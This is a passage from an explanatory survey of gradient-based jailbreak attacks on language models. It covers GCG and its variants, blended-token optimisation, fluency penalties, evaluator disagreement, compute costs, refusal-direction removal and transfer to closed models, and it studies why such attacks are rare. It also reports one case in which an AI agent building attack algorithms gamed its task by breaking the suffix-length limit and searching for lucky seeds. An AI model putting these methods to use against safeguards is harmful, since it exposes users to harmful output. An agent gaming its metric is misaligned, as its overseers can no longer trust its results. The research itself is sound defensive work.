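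Li and colleagues tried to improve the estimates. A language model consists of blocks, each of which adds the result of a calculation to its input. The backward pass therefore has two routes through each block on its way to the suffix, one through the calculation and one that bypasses it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, the gradients from the two routes pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks. When the researchers halved the contribution from the calculations, the share of suffixes that forced the exact target rose from 54% to 72%. When they reduced the contribution from the bypass route instead, the share fell to zero. The quality of the shortlist therefore matters a good deal, even though the attack uses forward passes to make the final choice.

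### Better shortlists, cheaper gradients and other positions

GCG's estimate depends on both the length of a step and how closely its direction matches the downhill direction. Xu and colleagues argue that long steps at a bad angle can therefore outrank short steps in the right direction. In the toy example, a fifth token E at (3, 4) would have the same estimated change as A, −6, but a true loss of 20. A shortlist of two would then contain A and E, and the attacker would never test B.

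TAO-Attack first ranks tokens by the cosine of the angle between each step and the downhill direction. The cosine is 1 for A, about 0.98 for B and 0.6 for E, so a shortlist of two would keep A and B and drop E. A stays on the list because its step points in exactly the right direction, even though it goes too far. The attacker then samples from the shortlist, favouring tokens with a larger predicted fall in the loss. This would favour A over B, so the attacker still needs the forward passes to reject A.

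Another refinement uses the gradient to choose which positions to change. The estimated change in loss from a replacement is the new token's derivative minus the current token's. The current token's derivative doesn't affect the ranking of replacements within a position, but it varies between positions, and GCG ignores it by picking positions uniformly at random. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) examined 1,000 rounds of GCG and found that the best candidates had usually replaced tokens with positive derivatives. Its proposed method searches only the positions of such tokens.

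*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass during the attack with a fitted linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass. In the paper's version of GCG, the attacker uses the predicted gradient to shortlist candidates and still chooses among them by true loss. On three open-weight models, this attack succeeded about as often as ordinary GCG and ran roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

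The same researchers also tried attacks that shift the embeddings in a single step along the predicted gradient, without comparing candidates. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the standard one-step attack did worse with predicted gradients than with exact ones on all three models, and on two of them it succeeded only about half as often. The toy example would predict this, since errors in the gradient do less damage when the attacker tests candidates before choosing one.

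The experiment doesn't show how much the gradient contributes to GCG, because its baseline was a single random suffix for each request, with no search. A more informative baseline would have shortlisted candidates at random and still selected among them by true loss. Ciosek and colleagues caution that each predictor is specific to one model and one kind of prompt, so an attacker may have to fit a new one whenever the model changes.

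Most work on GCG puts the optimised string after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) also used GCG to optimise strings placed before the request, and tested them on five open-weight models with 100 requests. Neither position was consistently better. Moving the string from the end to the start raised the success rate from 45% to 60% on Qwen but lowered it from 94% to 71% on Mistral.

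They also tried each finished string in both places, counting a success if either attempt worked. For the strings optimised to go first on Vicuna, this raised the success rate from 83% to 99%. Two attempts can't do worse than one, so some of the increase is not evidence that position matters. But testing a string in only one place can underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

### Optimising blends of tokens

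Another family of methods uses a continuous relaxation, which replaces each token in the suffix with a blend of tokens so that the attacker can take small steps. Each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and its embedding is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The loss changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so the attacker can use gradient descent. At the end, the attacker has to round each blend to a single token.

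Biswas and colleagues describe an earlier method that applies PGD to these blends. After each gradient step, the projection restores a valid set of probabilities, with no negative values and a sum of 1. Their own method, exponentiated gradient descent, multiplies instead of adding:

pᵥ ← pᵥ × exp(−η gᵥ) / Z.

Here η sets the step size, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose η is 1 and a position has three possible tokens, each with a probability of one third, whose derivatives are −1, 0 and 1. The new probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities can't become negative, and the attacker can update every position in the suffix at once, whereas GCG changes only one token per round.

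The difficulty comes when the attacker rounds the result to a token. In the toy example, the optimisation finds an equal blend of A and D, with the embedding (1, 0). The loss there is zero, but no token has that embedding. A and D each have a loss of 4, so rounding to either one gives a higher loss than the starting token had.

Biswas and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They add a term to the loss that penalises the distance between the blends and their rounded versions, which pushes each position towards a single token. They also round the suffix after every step, compute the true loss of the rounded version, and return the best one found. As in GCG, the final choice depends on forward passes with real tokens. Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic method converges if the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small enough, but the proof covers only the blends, not the rounded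 text. It also doesn't cover the variant they adopted to improve convergence, which uses Adam, a standard method for adjusting step sizes.

Methods that optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens have a mixed record. When Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, they compared it with two earlier methods of this kind, PEZ and GBDA, and neither got the model to output any of the exact target strings. Biswas and colleagues report higher success rates for their method than for three more recent baselines. The relaxation is therefore not hopeless, and results seem to depend heavily on how a method converts the stand-ins back to real tokens.

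### Keeping the text fluent

An attacker who wants to avoid telltale gibberish can add a second term to the loss:

minimise loss(s) + λ × (average of −log p(sᵢ | the tokens before sᵢ)).

The average is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, so fluent text keeps it small. The number λ sets how much of the attack's effect the attacker will give up for fluency. Cardoso and colleagues describe Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, which extends GCG by maintaining several prompts at once, each with a different λ. This produces prompts ranging from fluent ones with a weak effect to garbled ones with a strong effect. Its developers, like Cardoso and colleagues, used the method to study models rather than attack them. ADAPT starts with almost no penalty and increases it during the search, and users can exempt prompts that are already fluent enough.

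Attackers can also have a language model propose the replacements, so that most of them suit the surrounding text before any penalty applies. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) gets its proposals from a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, and uses the attack loss to choose both which positions to blank out and which tokens to put there.

Requiring fluent text narrows the search, sometimes drastically. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a version of HotFlip that replaced whole words in film reviews. To preserve the meaning, they required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the old one, and they did not replace common function words. One or two replacements fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. A jailbreaker has more options, because a suffix only has to read like text that someone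 might have written and doesn't have to preserve an earlier meaning.

### What a forced opening leaves open

The token-forcing loss covers only the first few words of the reply. Suppose the reader of detective novels finds a suffix that makes the chatbot begin with "The culprit is". The reply might continue "someone I can't name without spoiling the book", or "the person who committed the murder". The loss is close to zero in both cases, even though neither reply tells the reader who the culprit is.

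Li and colleagues' figures for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat show how often this can happen. Of the suffixes optimised for 100 harmful requests, 54% made the model produce the exact target, but the HarmBench judge counted only 38% of the attacks as successful. At least 16 of the 100 suffixes therefore met the optimisation target and still failed as attacks. The gap can be much wider. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) tested a GCG suffix on requests not used to optimise it. About 76% of the replies contained none of the usual refusal phrases, but two classifiers for harmful content found none in any of them. An attack's success rate can therefore depend almost entirely on who or what judges the replies.

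TAO-Attack modifies the loss to deal with both kinds of failure. In the first stage, Xu and colleagues reward the target opening and penalise refusals that might follow it, using examples they collect from the model beforehand. Once the model's reply begins roughly as intended, they switch to a second stage and penalise the model's current continuation. In the detective example, the first stage would make "someone I can't name" less probable, and the second would do the same to "the person who committed the murder". The second stage can't steer the model towards the right continuation, because the attacker doesn't know what that is, so the next one may be just as empty.

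A low loss doesn't even guarantee that the model will produce the target opening. *Don't Say No* (2024) suggests that averaging the loss over the target's tokens can hide a high loss on the first one. If the first token of a ten-token target has a probability of 0.02 and the other nine have 0.99 each, the average loss is 0.40. It is also 0.40 if all ten have a probability of 0.67. In the second case, software that always picks the most probable token will produce the whole target. In the first, it will almost certainly start with a different token, perhaps the beginning of a refusal, and the nine high probabilities won't apply because they depend on the target's first token. When the researchers compared 50 suffixes from the last step of a search, the one with the lowest loss was not the most successful.

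When a model reasons before it answers, its first words are further from its final answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) notes that the reasoning can exceed 1,000 tokens, which makes it infeasible to optimise for an answer that comes after it. The researchers instead targeted the beginning of the reasoning. This approach depends on an affirmative start still leading the model to comply after it has written the rest of its reasoning.

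Some suffixes have effects that the loss does not optimise for. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analysed over 1,000 GCG suffixes for Google's Gemma 2, each optimised for a single request. Most of them also worked on more than 2% of the other requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers then wrote the affirmative opening into the model's reply themselves, which should have made the suffix unnecessary, but attacks with a GCG suffix still succeeded more often than attacks with a meaningless one. The suffix's influence on the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply mattered most. When the researchers blocked that influence, many of the jailbreaks failed.

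The loss suits an attacker better when they know the whole desired output in advance. For example, an attacker who wants a prompt injection to make an assistant display a particular link can use the complete link as the target, so nothing important depends on what the model writes after it. But exact wording is harder to force, as it was on LLaVA. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, GCG got the model to attempt 99% of harmful requests but to output only 88% of the exact target strings.

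## Experiments with full access to the weights: success rates and computing cost

Researchers who attack a model on their own computers have exact gradients, unlimited attempts and no filter to get past, which are the best conditions an attacker could hope for. Gradient-based attacks often succeed under these conditions, so their rarity elsewhere needs further explanation. The success rate depends heavily on the model, the search method and how success is judged, and the attacks take far more computation than an ordinary prompt.

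### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open-weight chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Their benchmark, AdvBench, contains 500 harmful strings, which the attack must make the model output word for word, and 500 harmful requests. They ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests. They also optimised one shared suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. Every search ran for 500 steps, and they gave AutoPrompt, GCG's predecessor, the same number of steps and tests per step.

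| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama-2, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings, separate searches | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Requests, separate searches | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| 25 requests, shared suffix | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| 100 new requests, same shared suffix | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

Vicuna was an easy target, since AutoPrompt got it to attempt nearly as many requests as GCG did. The Llama-2 results are more informative, but a little odd. A suffix made for one request succeeded 56% of the time, while a shared suffix worked on 84% of requests that weren't used to optimise it. The shared search may have done better partly because it used more computation, testing each candidate on up to 25 requests instead of one. The 56% can't reflect the model's resistance alone, because suffixes that worked on most requests existed and the separate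 searches often failed to find one.

Image attacks on open VLMs also had high success rates in the same year, as in Bailey and colleagues' jailbreaks of LLaVA. Zou and colleagues remark that image attackers often needed to force only the first token of the reply, and suggest that this is because an image offers more to optimise. All of these figures come from small research models of 2023, so they show that the methods can work but are weak evidence of how well they would work on a current system.

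### How the judge changes the success rate

Zou and colleagues count an attack on a request as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out, and note that recognising such an attempt may take human judgement. Later papers associate their work with a much cruder test, in which software searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and records a success if it finds none.

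*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* reports that its GCG suffix had a success rate of 76% by this test but 0% by two classifiers of harmful content. The paper also ran the test without any attack. On Llama-2, 39% of the replies to plain harmful requests counted as successes, although both classifiers labeled all of them harmless. For another gradient method, the paper reports a success rate of 100% on the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, but notes that the model had become incoherent. Incoherent replies can count as successes because they contain no refusal phrases.

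In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies. They generated the replies by running GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for all 520 requests in their copy of AdvBench. One researcher also labelled every reply by hand under written guidelines. By the hand labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, or 48 replies. The refusal-phrase test missed seven of these and counted 27 others as successes, for a total of 68.

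Which model appeared weaker depended on the evaluator. A classifier from HarmBench put the attack success rate at 4.4% against Llama-2 and 1.9% against Llama-3, largely because it did not count many of Llama-3's answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation service reversed the order, with 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3. It evaluates only the reply, not the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and found that 23 did not define harm.

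Every evaluator in this experiment measured a success rate of 7.7% or less on both models, far below the 56% that GCG achieved on Llama-2 in 2023. The choice of judge can't explain a gap that large, so the two teams probably ran their searches differently in ways that affected the results. The 2026 experiment compared judges, and the paper warns against using it as a benchmark of attacks. Still, it shows that "GCG works on Llama-2" is too vague a claim to reason from, because on the same model GCG can succeed on most requests or on almost none.

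### AI agents devise better optimisers

More than 30 methods have built on GCG or competed with it since 2023. Their published success rates are hard to compare because their inventors tested them on different models with different amounts of computation. *Claudini* (2026) gave 33 existing methods the same number of arithmetic operations, then asked AI agents to improve on them. An agent (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments) read the code and results of the earlier methods, wrote a new algorithm to search for adversarial strings, tested it and used the results to plan the next one.

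The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that labels messages safe or unsafe so that a product can block the unsafe ones. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a harmful message safe. On 40 queries that the agent had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best earlier method succeeded 48% of the time. The best algorithms from two independent runs of the agent reached 75% and 80%.

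These percentages correspond to 19, 30 and 32 of the 40 queries. The paper reports the most successful of about 100 algorithms from each run, apparently judged by their results on those same queries, so luck may have raised the top figures somewhat. However, the loss fell from 0.91 with the best earlier method to 0.23 with the agent's, which suggests that the improvement is real. A jailbreaker who got a message past this model would still have to get an answer from the model behind it.

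The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted material. In each of 50 test cases, the attacker had to make the model output one fixed word instead of answering the user. The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases after automatic tuning, and the best agent-designed methods succeeded in 100%. On a version with 8 billion parameters, the agents' best algorithm reached a 92% success rate.

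The agents had developed these algorithms on three unrelated 7-billion-parameter models, with the task of making the models output random sequences of tokens. *Claudini* describes this as transfer, but only the algorithms transferred. Each adversarial string still came from a search using the target's own gradients, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could succeed without the target's weights.

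Published methods, once tuned, already defeated a model trained specifically against prompt injection in 82% of cases. For explaining why these attacks are rare, that result matters about as much as the agents' 100%. The agents improved on published methods mainly by combining and tuning existing ideas, and they depended on having access to those ideas. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access instead of the full library, its best loss on one task was 2.12 instead of 0.12.

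Larger models are not necessarily safer. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, the gradient method tried on Gemma 3 succeeded 58% of the time on the model with 1 billion parameters, 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion, even by the generous refusal-phrase test. But the experiments had limited computing power, and Gemma 3's large vocabulary makes the search harder. In *Claudini*, the attack succeeded every time on a model almost six times as large as the largest Gemma tested. The results are not directly comparable, because the attack in *Claudini* only had to force one known word, which is easier to optimise for than a useful answer to a forbidden question.

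### The cost of one standard run

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter and every token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens of request, suffix and target, that is

2 × 7×10⁹ × 100 = 1.4×10¹² operations.

A standard GCG run has 500 steps and tests 512 candidates in each, so it needs 256,000 forward passes:

256,000 × 1.4×10¹² ≈ 3.6×10¹⁷ operations.

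Each step also needs a gradient, which takes about as much computation as three forward passes, but the gradients add less than 1% to the total for the run. An accelerator, the kind of processor that runs such models, would finish in about an hour if it sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Measured times are on the order of an hour. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports roughly two hours per request using the original code and standard settings on Nvidia A100 and A6000 processors. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, a GCG run took 81 minutes, while a continuous relaxation took 2.5 minutes on the same hardware and did at least as well by the refusal-phrase test. *Sockpuppetting* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that write the beginning of the model's reply, ran 100 separate GCG searches on each of three models. These took 18 to 24 A100-hours per model,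 or 11 to 14 minutes per search. Steps, candidates and software all affect these times, so an hour is only a rough guide.

An ordinary exchange of 300 tokens with the same model takes

2 × 7×10⁹ × 300 = 4.2×10¹² operations.

One GCG run therefore uses as much computation as about 85,000 such exchanges. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, the run costs about $3 and each exchange less than a hundredth of a cent. A price of $3 would deter hardly anyone, but an attacker still has reason to try a few dozen rewordings first, because they cost almost nothing even if they all fail.

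Reusing an optimised string reduces the computation needed per target. A scammer who sends one string to 10,000 inboxes uses as much computation per inbox as eight or nine ordinary exchanges require. The shared suffix on Llama-2 worked on most new requests without further search. *Sockpuppetting* put the computation for a universal GCG suffix at 4 to 6 A100-hours per model, between a sixth and a third of that for the 100 separate searches.

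Attacks on images take even less computation. PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step and has no candidates to test, so 500 steps take about as much computation as 1,500 forward passes. If the image and text together take up 700 tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.5×10¹⁶ operations, or two and a half minutes on the same accelerator. The computation required is probably not what keeps attackers from using adversarial images against open-weight VLMs.

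The better results of 2026 did not require much more computation. *Claudini* allowed 3×10¹⁷ operations per attack on the safeguard model, slightly less than the standard GCG run above. It allowed 10¹⁷ on the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, which would take about 17 minutes at 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 10¹⁸ on the larger one, which would take about three hours at the same speed.

### Gradients against cheaper attacks

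An attacker who can choose between methods will compare what each costs for the same result. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured this for three attacks on open-weight models:

- GCG, with 128 candidates per step instead of the usual 512.
- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal.
- Prompt templates, a set of eight ready-made disguises such as role play or an unusual encoding, from which the attacker picks at random.

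Each attack had up to ten attempts per request. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reply after every attempt, and the attack stopped at the first success. The researchers used 200 requests from HarmBench and repeated everything with ten random seeds. They calculated the average computation per request that an attack had used by the time it had succeeded on half of the requests. They call this the cost of reaching 50% risk and give it in TFLOPs, where one TFLOP is 10¹² operations.

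| Model | GCG: TFLOPs to 50% | PAIR: TFLOPs to 50% | Templates: TFLOPs to 50% | GCG: success after ten attempts | PAIR: success after ten attempts | Templates: success after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4B | not reached | 31 | 21 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
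| Qwen3, 4B, extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Tulu 3, 8B, base | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, 8B, after example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, 8B, after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 8B, final | 504 | 72 | 26 | 54% | 79% | 90% |

(B stands for billion parameters. The Tulu 3 rows follow one model through successive stages of training.)

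On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 17 times as much computation as templates to reach 50% risk, and succeeded less often after ten attempts. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the computation needed rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. The pattern was almost the same on JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests, although some of those requests come from HarmBench.

The Qwen3 model with extra safety training resisted PAIR better than the standard model did, but GCG's success rate was higher against it, at 67% compared with 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used natural-language attacks and therefore didn't prepare the model for optimised strings. If so, training mainly against the attacks that users commonly attempt could leave a model more exposed to rarer ones.

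### Checking the cost formula

The paper's table doesn't agree with its formula. For a template attempt, Ehghaghi and colleagues add the cost of the target's reply to the cost of the judge:

cost = 2 × (target's parameters) × (reply length) + 2 × (judge's parameters) × (judge's input length).

The researchers report an average judge input of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, this comes to at least 29 TFLOPs per verdict. Every request needs at least one verdict, yet the table lists a total of 8 TFLOPs for templates on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 23 on the largest. The table can be right only if the judge's input was no longer than about 500 tokens. According to an appendix, the researchers cut the request and reply to 2,500 characters in total before passing them to the judge. This suggests that the stated length is wrong and the table is closer to the truth,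 but nothing in the paper confirms it.

Some of GCG's figures also look too low. By the formula, a step on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 requires at least 168 TFLOPs, but the base model's entry is 59. A likely reason is that the first attempt comes before any search, so a request that succeeds immediately uses very little compute.

Counting the judge's compute also distorts the comparison between model sizes. The judge uses the same amount whatever the target, and on the smallest model it accounts for nearly all the compute of a template attempt. An attacker can read the replies instead. Without the judge, the compute for each template attempt would grow with the size of the target, 14-fold from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, provided the replies stayed the same length. The contrast between 20-fold and 2.8-fold is therefore largely a result of including the judge. The success rates don't depend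 on that choice, and they fall more for GCG than for templates as the models grow.

GCG also looks worse per step when the judge is left out. With 100 tokens of request and suffix and a reply of 250 tokens, one GCG step takes about 53 times as much computation as one template attempt, at any model size. Both are small amounts of computation, since at 10¹⁴ operations a second the table's 400 TFLOPs would take four seconds and its 23 TFLOPs about a quarter of a second. The actual experiments were slower. On a single Nvidia L40S processor, GCG took 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, and the other two attacks took half an hour to an hour.

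### Ten steps are not a full attack

In ten steps with 128 candidates each, GCG tests 1,280 suffixes, or 0.5% of the 256,000 in a standard run. The entry of 400 TFLOPs for Qwen2.5-7B corresponds to an average of about two rounds of search per request. After two rounds, at least 18 of the 20 exclamation marks in the starting suffix remain, so optimisation may have contributed little to many of these successes. "Not reached" means that GCG succeeded on fewer than half of the requests within ten steps, and a full run might well reach half.

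GCG can outperform PAIR when the search runs longer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) ran GCG for 250 steps and PAIR for 20 on Vicuna-7B, using 100 requests and a language model as the judge. GCG succeeded on 54% of requests and PAIR on 17%. A one-step attack that rewords the request persuasively succeeded on about 16%. The GCG implementation used a shortcut for testing candidates, and each attack ran only once per request. Vicuna is also an old model with weak defences. Still, the result contradicts any general claim that automated rewording beats gradients when an attacker has the weights. GCG needs many steps to become effective, and Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped long before that point.

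Their judge may also have favoured PAIR. It received the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so PAIR could succeed with a prompt that had drifted from the original goal. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR starts from a question about downloading files from a piracy site without being caught. By the tenth attempt, the prompt is about sharing open-source software efficiently. The model gives an ordinary answer, and the judge records a success.

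Ehghaghi and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their attacks adapted to a defence, that all their models were small by current standards, and that they counted a trivial success the same as a dangerous one.

The paper also tested optimising suffixes on a small surrogate and using them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The success rate was 15% on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench. It rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more computation on the surrogate did not help within the ten-step limit. The paper identifies the surrogate as the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 after preference training in its description of the experiment, but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results. The table gives no success rate for Qwen3-8B without a suffix, so some of the 15% may be requests that the model would have answered anyway. Using the surrogate saved computation, but the success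 rate was far below the 99% that GCG achieved on Qwen2.5-0.5B itself.

### Costs that operation counts leave out

Failed runs can use more computing time than the successful run itself. If each search takes an hour and succeeds 56% of the time, as in the 2023 tests on Llama-2, one success takes 1.8 hours on average. At the 4.2% success rate that Wan and colleagues found for the same model, it takes about 24 hours. Someone also has to check which replies are usable.

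A lack of memory is harder to overcome than a lack of speed, which an attacker can make up for by running the attack longer. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes and fit on one good graphics card. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes, about three times the memory of the 48-gigabyte processors that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, and computing gradients takes still more. An attacker with a single card may be able to run a compressed version of such a model, but the gradients will then be those of a slightly different model.

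Tuning also takes a lot of computation. For the random-token task, *Claudini* tuned 25 earlier methods with 100 trials each, and the agent ran another 100 experiments. If each of the agent's experiments used the full 10¹⁷ operations on all five of its training targets, the series took about 140 hours at 10¹⁴ operations a second, several hundred times as long as one attack within that budget. The project published the resulting algorithms, so later attackers can start from them without repeating the tuning.

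Attackers also used to need the expertise to understand the model's chat format, get the search code to run and recognise why a search had stalled. The agents in *Claudini* did much of this work without help, so from 2026 onwards lack of expertise should explain less of why these attacks are rare. The agents still needed supervision. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began to cheat by lengthening the suffix beyond the permitted limit and searching for lucky random seeds, which lowered the training loss without improving the results on new queries.

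### What else the weights allow

Anyone who can compute a model's gradients has its weights, and can use them without searching for an adversarial string. For example, they can write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue from there, so they don't need a suffix to force those words. *Sockpuppetting* reports that this method requires no optimisation.

An attacker can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. The attacker first calculates the average difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. This difference gives a direction that is closely tied to refusal. The attacker then subtracts the part of every internal state that lies along this direction, or changes the weights to the same effect. The direction needs to be calculated only once per model, and each request then takes the same amount of computation as an ordinary prompt.

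Wan and colleagues tested this method and GCG on the same models and requests. All eight evaluators scored it 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, it produced harmful replies to 54% of requests according to one classifier and 62% according to another, while the GCG suffix produced none according to either. Like retraining, this method leaves a jailbreaker who has the weights with little reason to use GCG, even if GCG comes to need far less computing.

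## Experiments on transfer to models whose weights are hidden

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can't retrain it or edit out its refusals, so a gradient-based attack would be most useful against models whose weights are hidden. But the attacker has to optimise the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. How often attacks transfer depends on the attacker's goal. Text jailbreaks sometimes transfer and image jailbreaks hardly ever do, but images altered to make a model misdescribe them often work on the newest closed models.

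### What a service gives away

A closed service returns only text. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights, the instructions that the company places around the user's message, or the filters on the model's input and output, and the company can change any of these without notice.

Some services also return token probabilities, which can partly replace a gradient because the attacker can use them to calculate a candidate suffix's loss. In GCG, that calculation would replace the forward passes that test candidates, but not the backward pass that produces the shortlist, so the attacker would have to take the shortlist from a surrogate model or do without one. A standard run tests 256,000 candidates and would need a query for each, enough for a company to notice.

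Fine-tuning services can leak similar information. Some companies let customers train a closed model further on their own examples and show them the training loss, the same kind of quantity that token forcing lowers. A company can reduce the leak by reporting the loss less precisely, but customers use the loss to check that training is working.

Many products run on open-weight models that a company hosts behind its own interface. An attacker who identifies the model can download the same weights and compute exact gradients. The attack still has to work despite the company's hidden instructions, filters and any compression of the weights, but it doesn't have to transfer to a different model.

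A company may also fine-tune an open-weight model on its own data and keep the result private. The attacker then has the original weights but not the fine-tuned ones, and how well an attack transfers depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged about four months behind closed ones. Attackers can therefore get surrogates nearly as capable as their targets. But two equally capable models can process an input very differently, so a short lag doesn't guarantee good transfer. The short lag may matter more because more companies can build products on open-weight models as those models improve.

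### The 2023 suffixes on closed models

The belief that hiding a model's weights offers little protection comes largely from the original GCG experiments. Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models and two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot. Each search used 25 harmful requests. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests to closed models, including PaLM 2, which Google's chatbot Bard used at the time.

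| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
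| At least one of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the figures in the last row, which describe an attacker who tries up to four suffixes per request and stops at the first success. The result for the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco better indicates how often a single attempt with one suffix works. That suffix succeeded on 29.1% of requests to GPT-4, which complied with 8.0% without a suffix. The Vicuna row also slightly overstates success, because the researchers picked the better of two suffixes after seeing the results.

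The success criterion for PaLM 2 was even looser. The researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, so the 66.0% figure allows up to 32 replies per request. The paper also gives two different success rates for GPT-4 with the four suffixes combined, 46.9% in its table and 53.6% in its text.

Extra suffixes helped less on GPT-4 than they would have if they had succeeded independently of each other. In that case, three of them, with success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%, would have covered about 65% of requests, but all four together covered only 46.9%. The suffixes evidently tended to work on the same requests, so an attacker who failed with one was less likely to succeed with the next.

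Claude 2 already resisted nearly all the attacks, which succeeded on about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suggest that a content filter may have contributed, since Claude's chat interface seemed to screen messages before the model saw them. In their published example of a Claude 2 jailbreak, they first set up a word game that replaced key terms in the request. They also report that one of them reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and that nearly all of them then worked. It isn't clear how many of the reworded requests would have worked without a suffix.

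The success rate on GPT-3.5 was probably high because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Research on image classifiers had shown that attacks built on a copy trained on a model's outputs transfer to that model much better than attacks built on an unrelated model. If this is right, GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target for a Vicuna suffix, and its result is weak evidence about closed models in general.

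More optimisation didn't reliably help either. During the search on the surrogates, Vicuna and Guanaco, the success rate on other models rose over roughly the first half of the 500 steps, then fell while the surrogates' loss continued to drop, because the suffix was increasingly fitted to their peculiarities. An attacker who sees only the surrogates' loss can't tell when to stop without trying intermediate suffixes on the target.

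Zou and colleagues sent their preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their examples to stop working. The operator of a closed model can block a known string or train the model to refuse it, so even a suffix that transfers well may not work for long.

### Why the suffixes proved less universal

Zou and colleagues also tested several open models, and some complied nearly every time. But asking Pythia-12B, one of these models, to begin its reply with "Sure, here's" also worked nearly every time, so the suffix was barely needed. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the experiment on 13 open models, including several with more thorough safety training.

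The researchers optimised three suffixes on each of the three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that the 2023 paper had recommended. They used Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, to assess the replies. To measure a suffix's effect, they subtracted the percentage of harmful replies without it from the percentage with it, and counted negative differences as zero.

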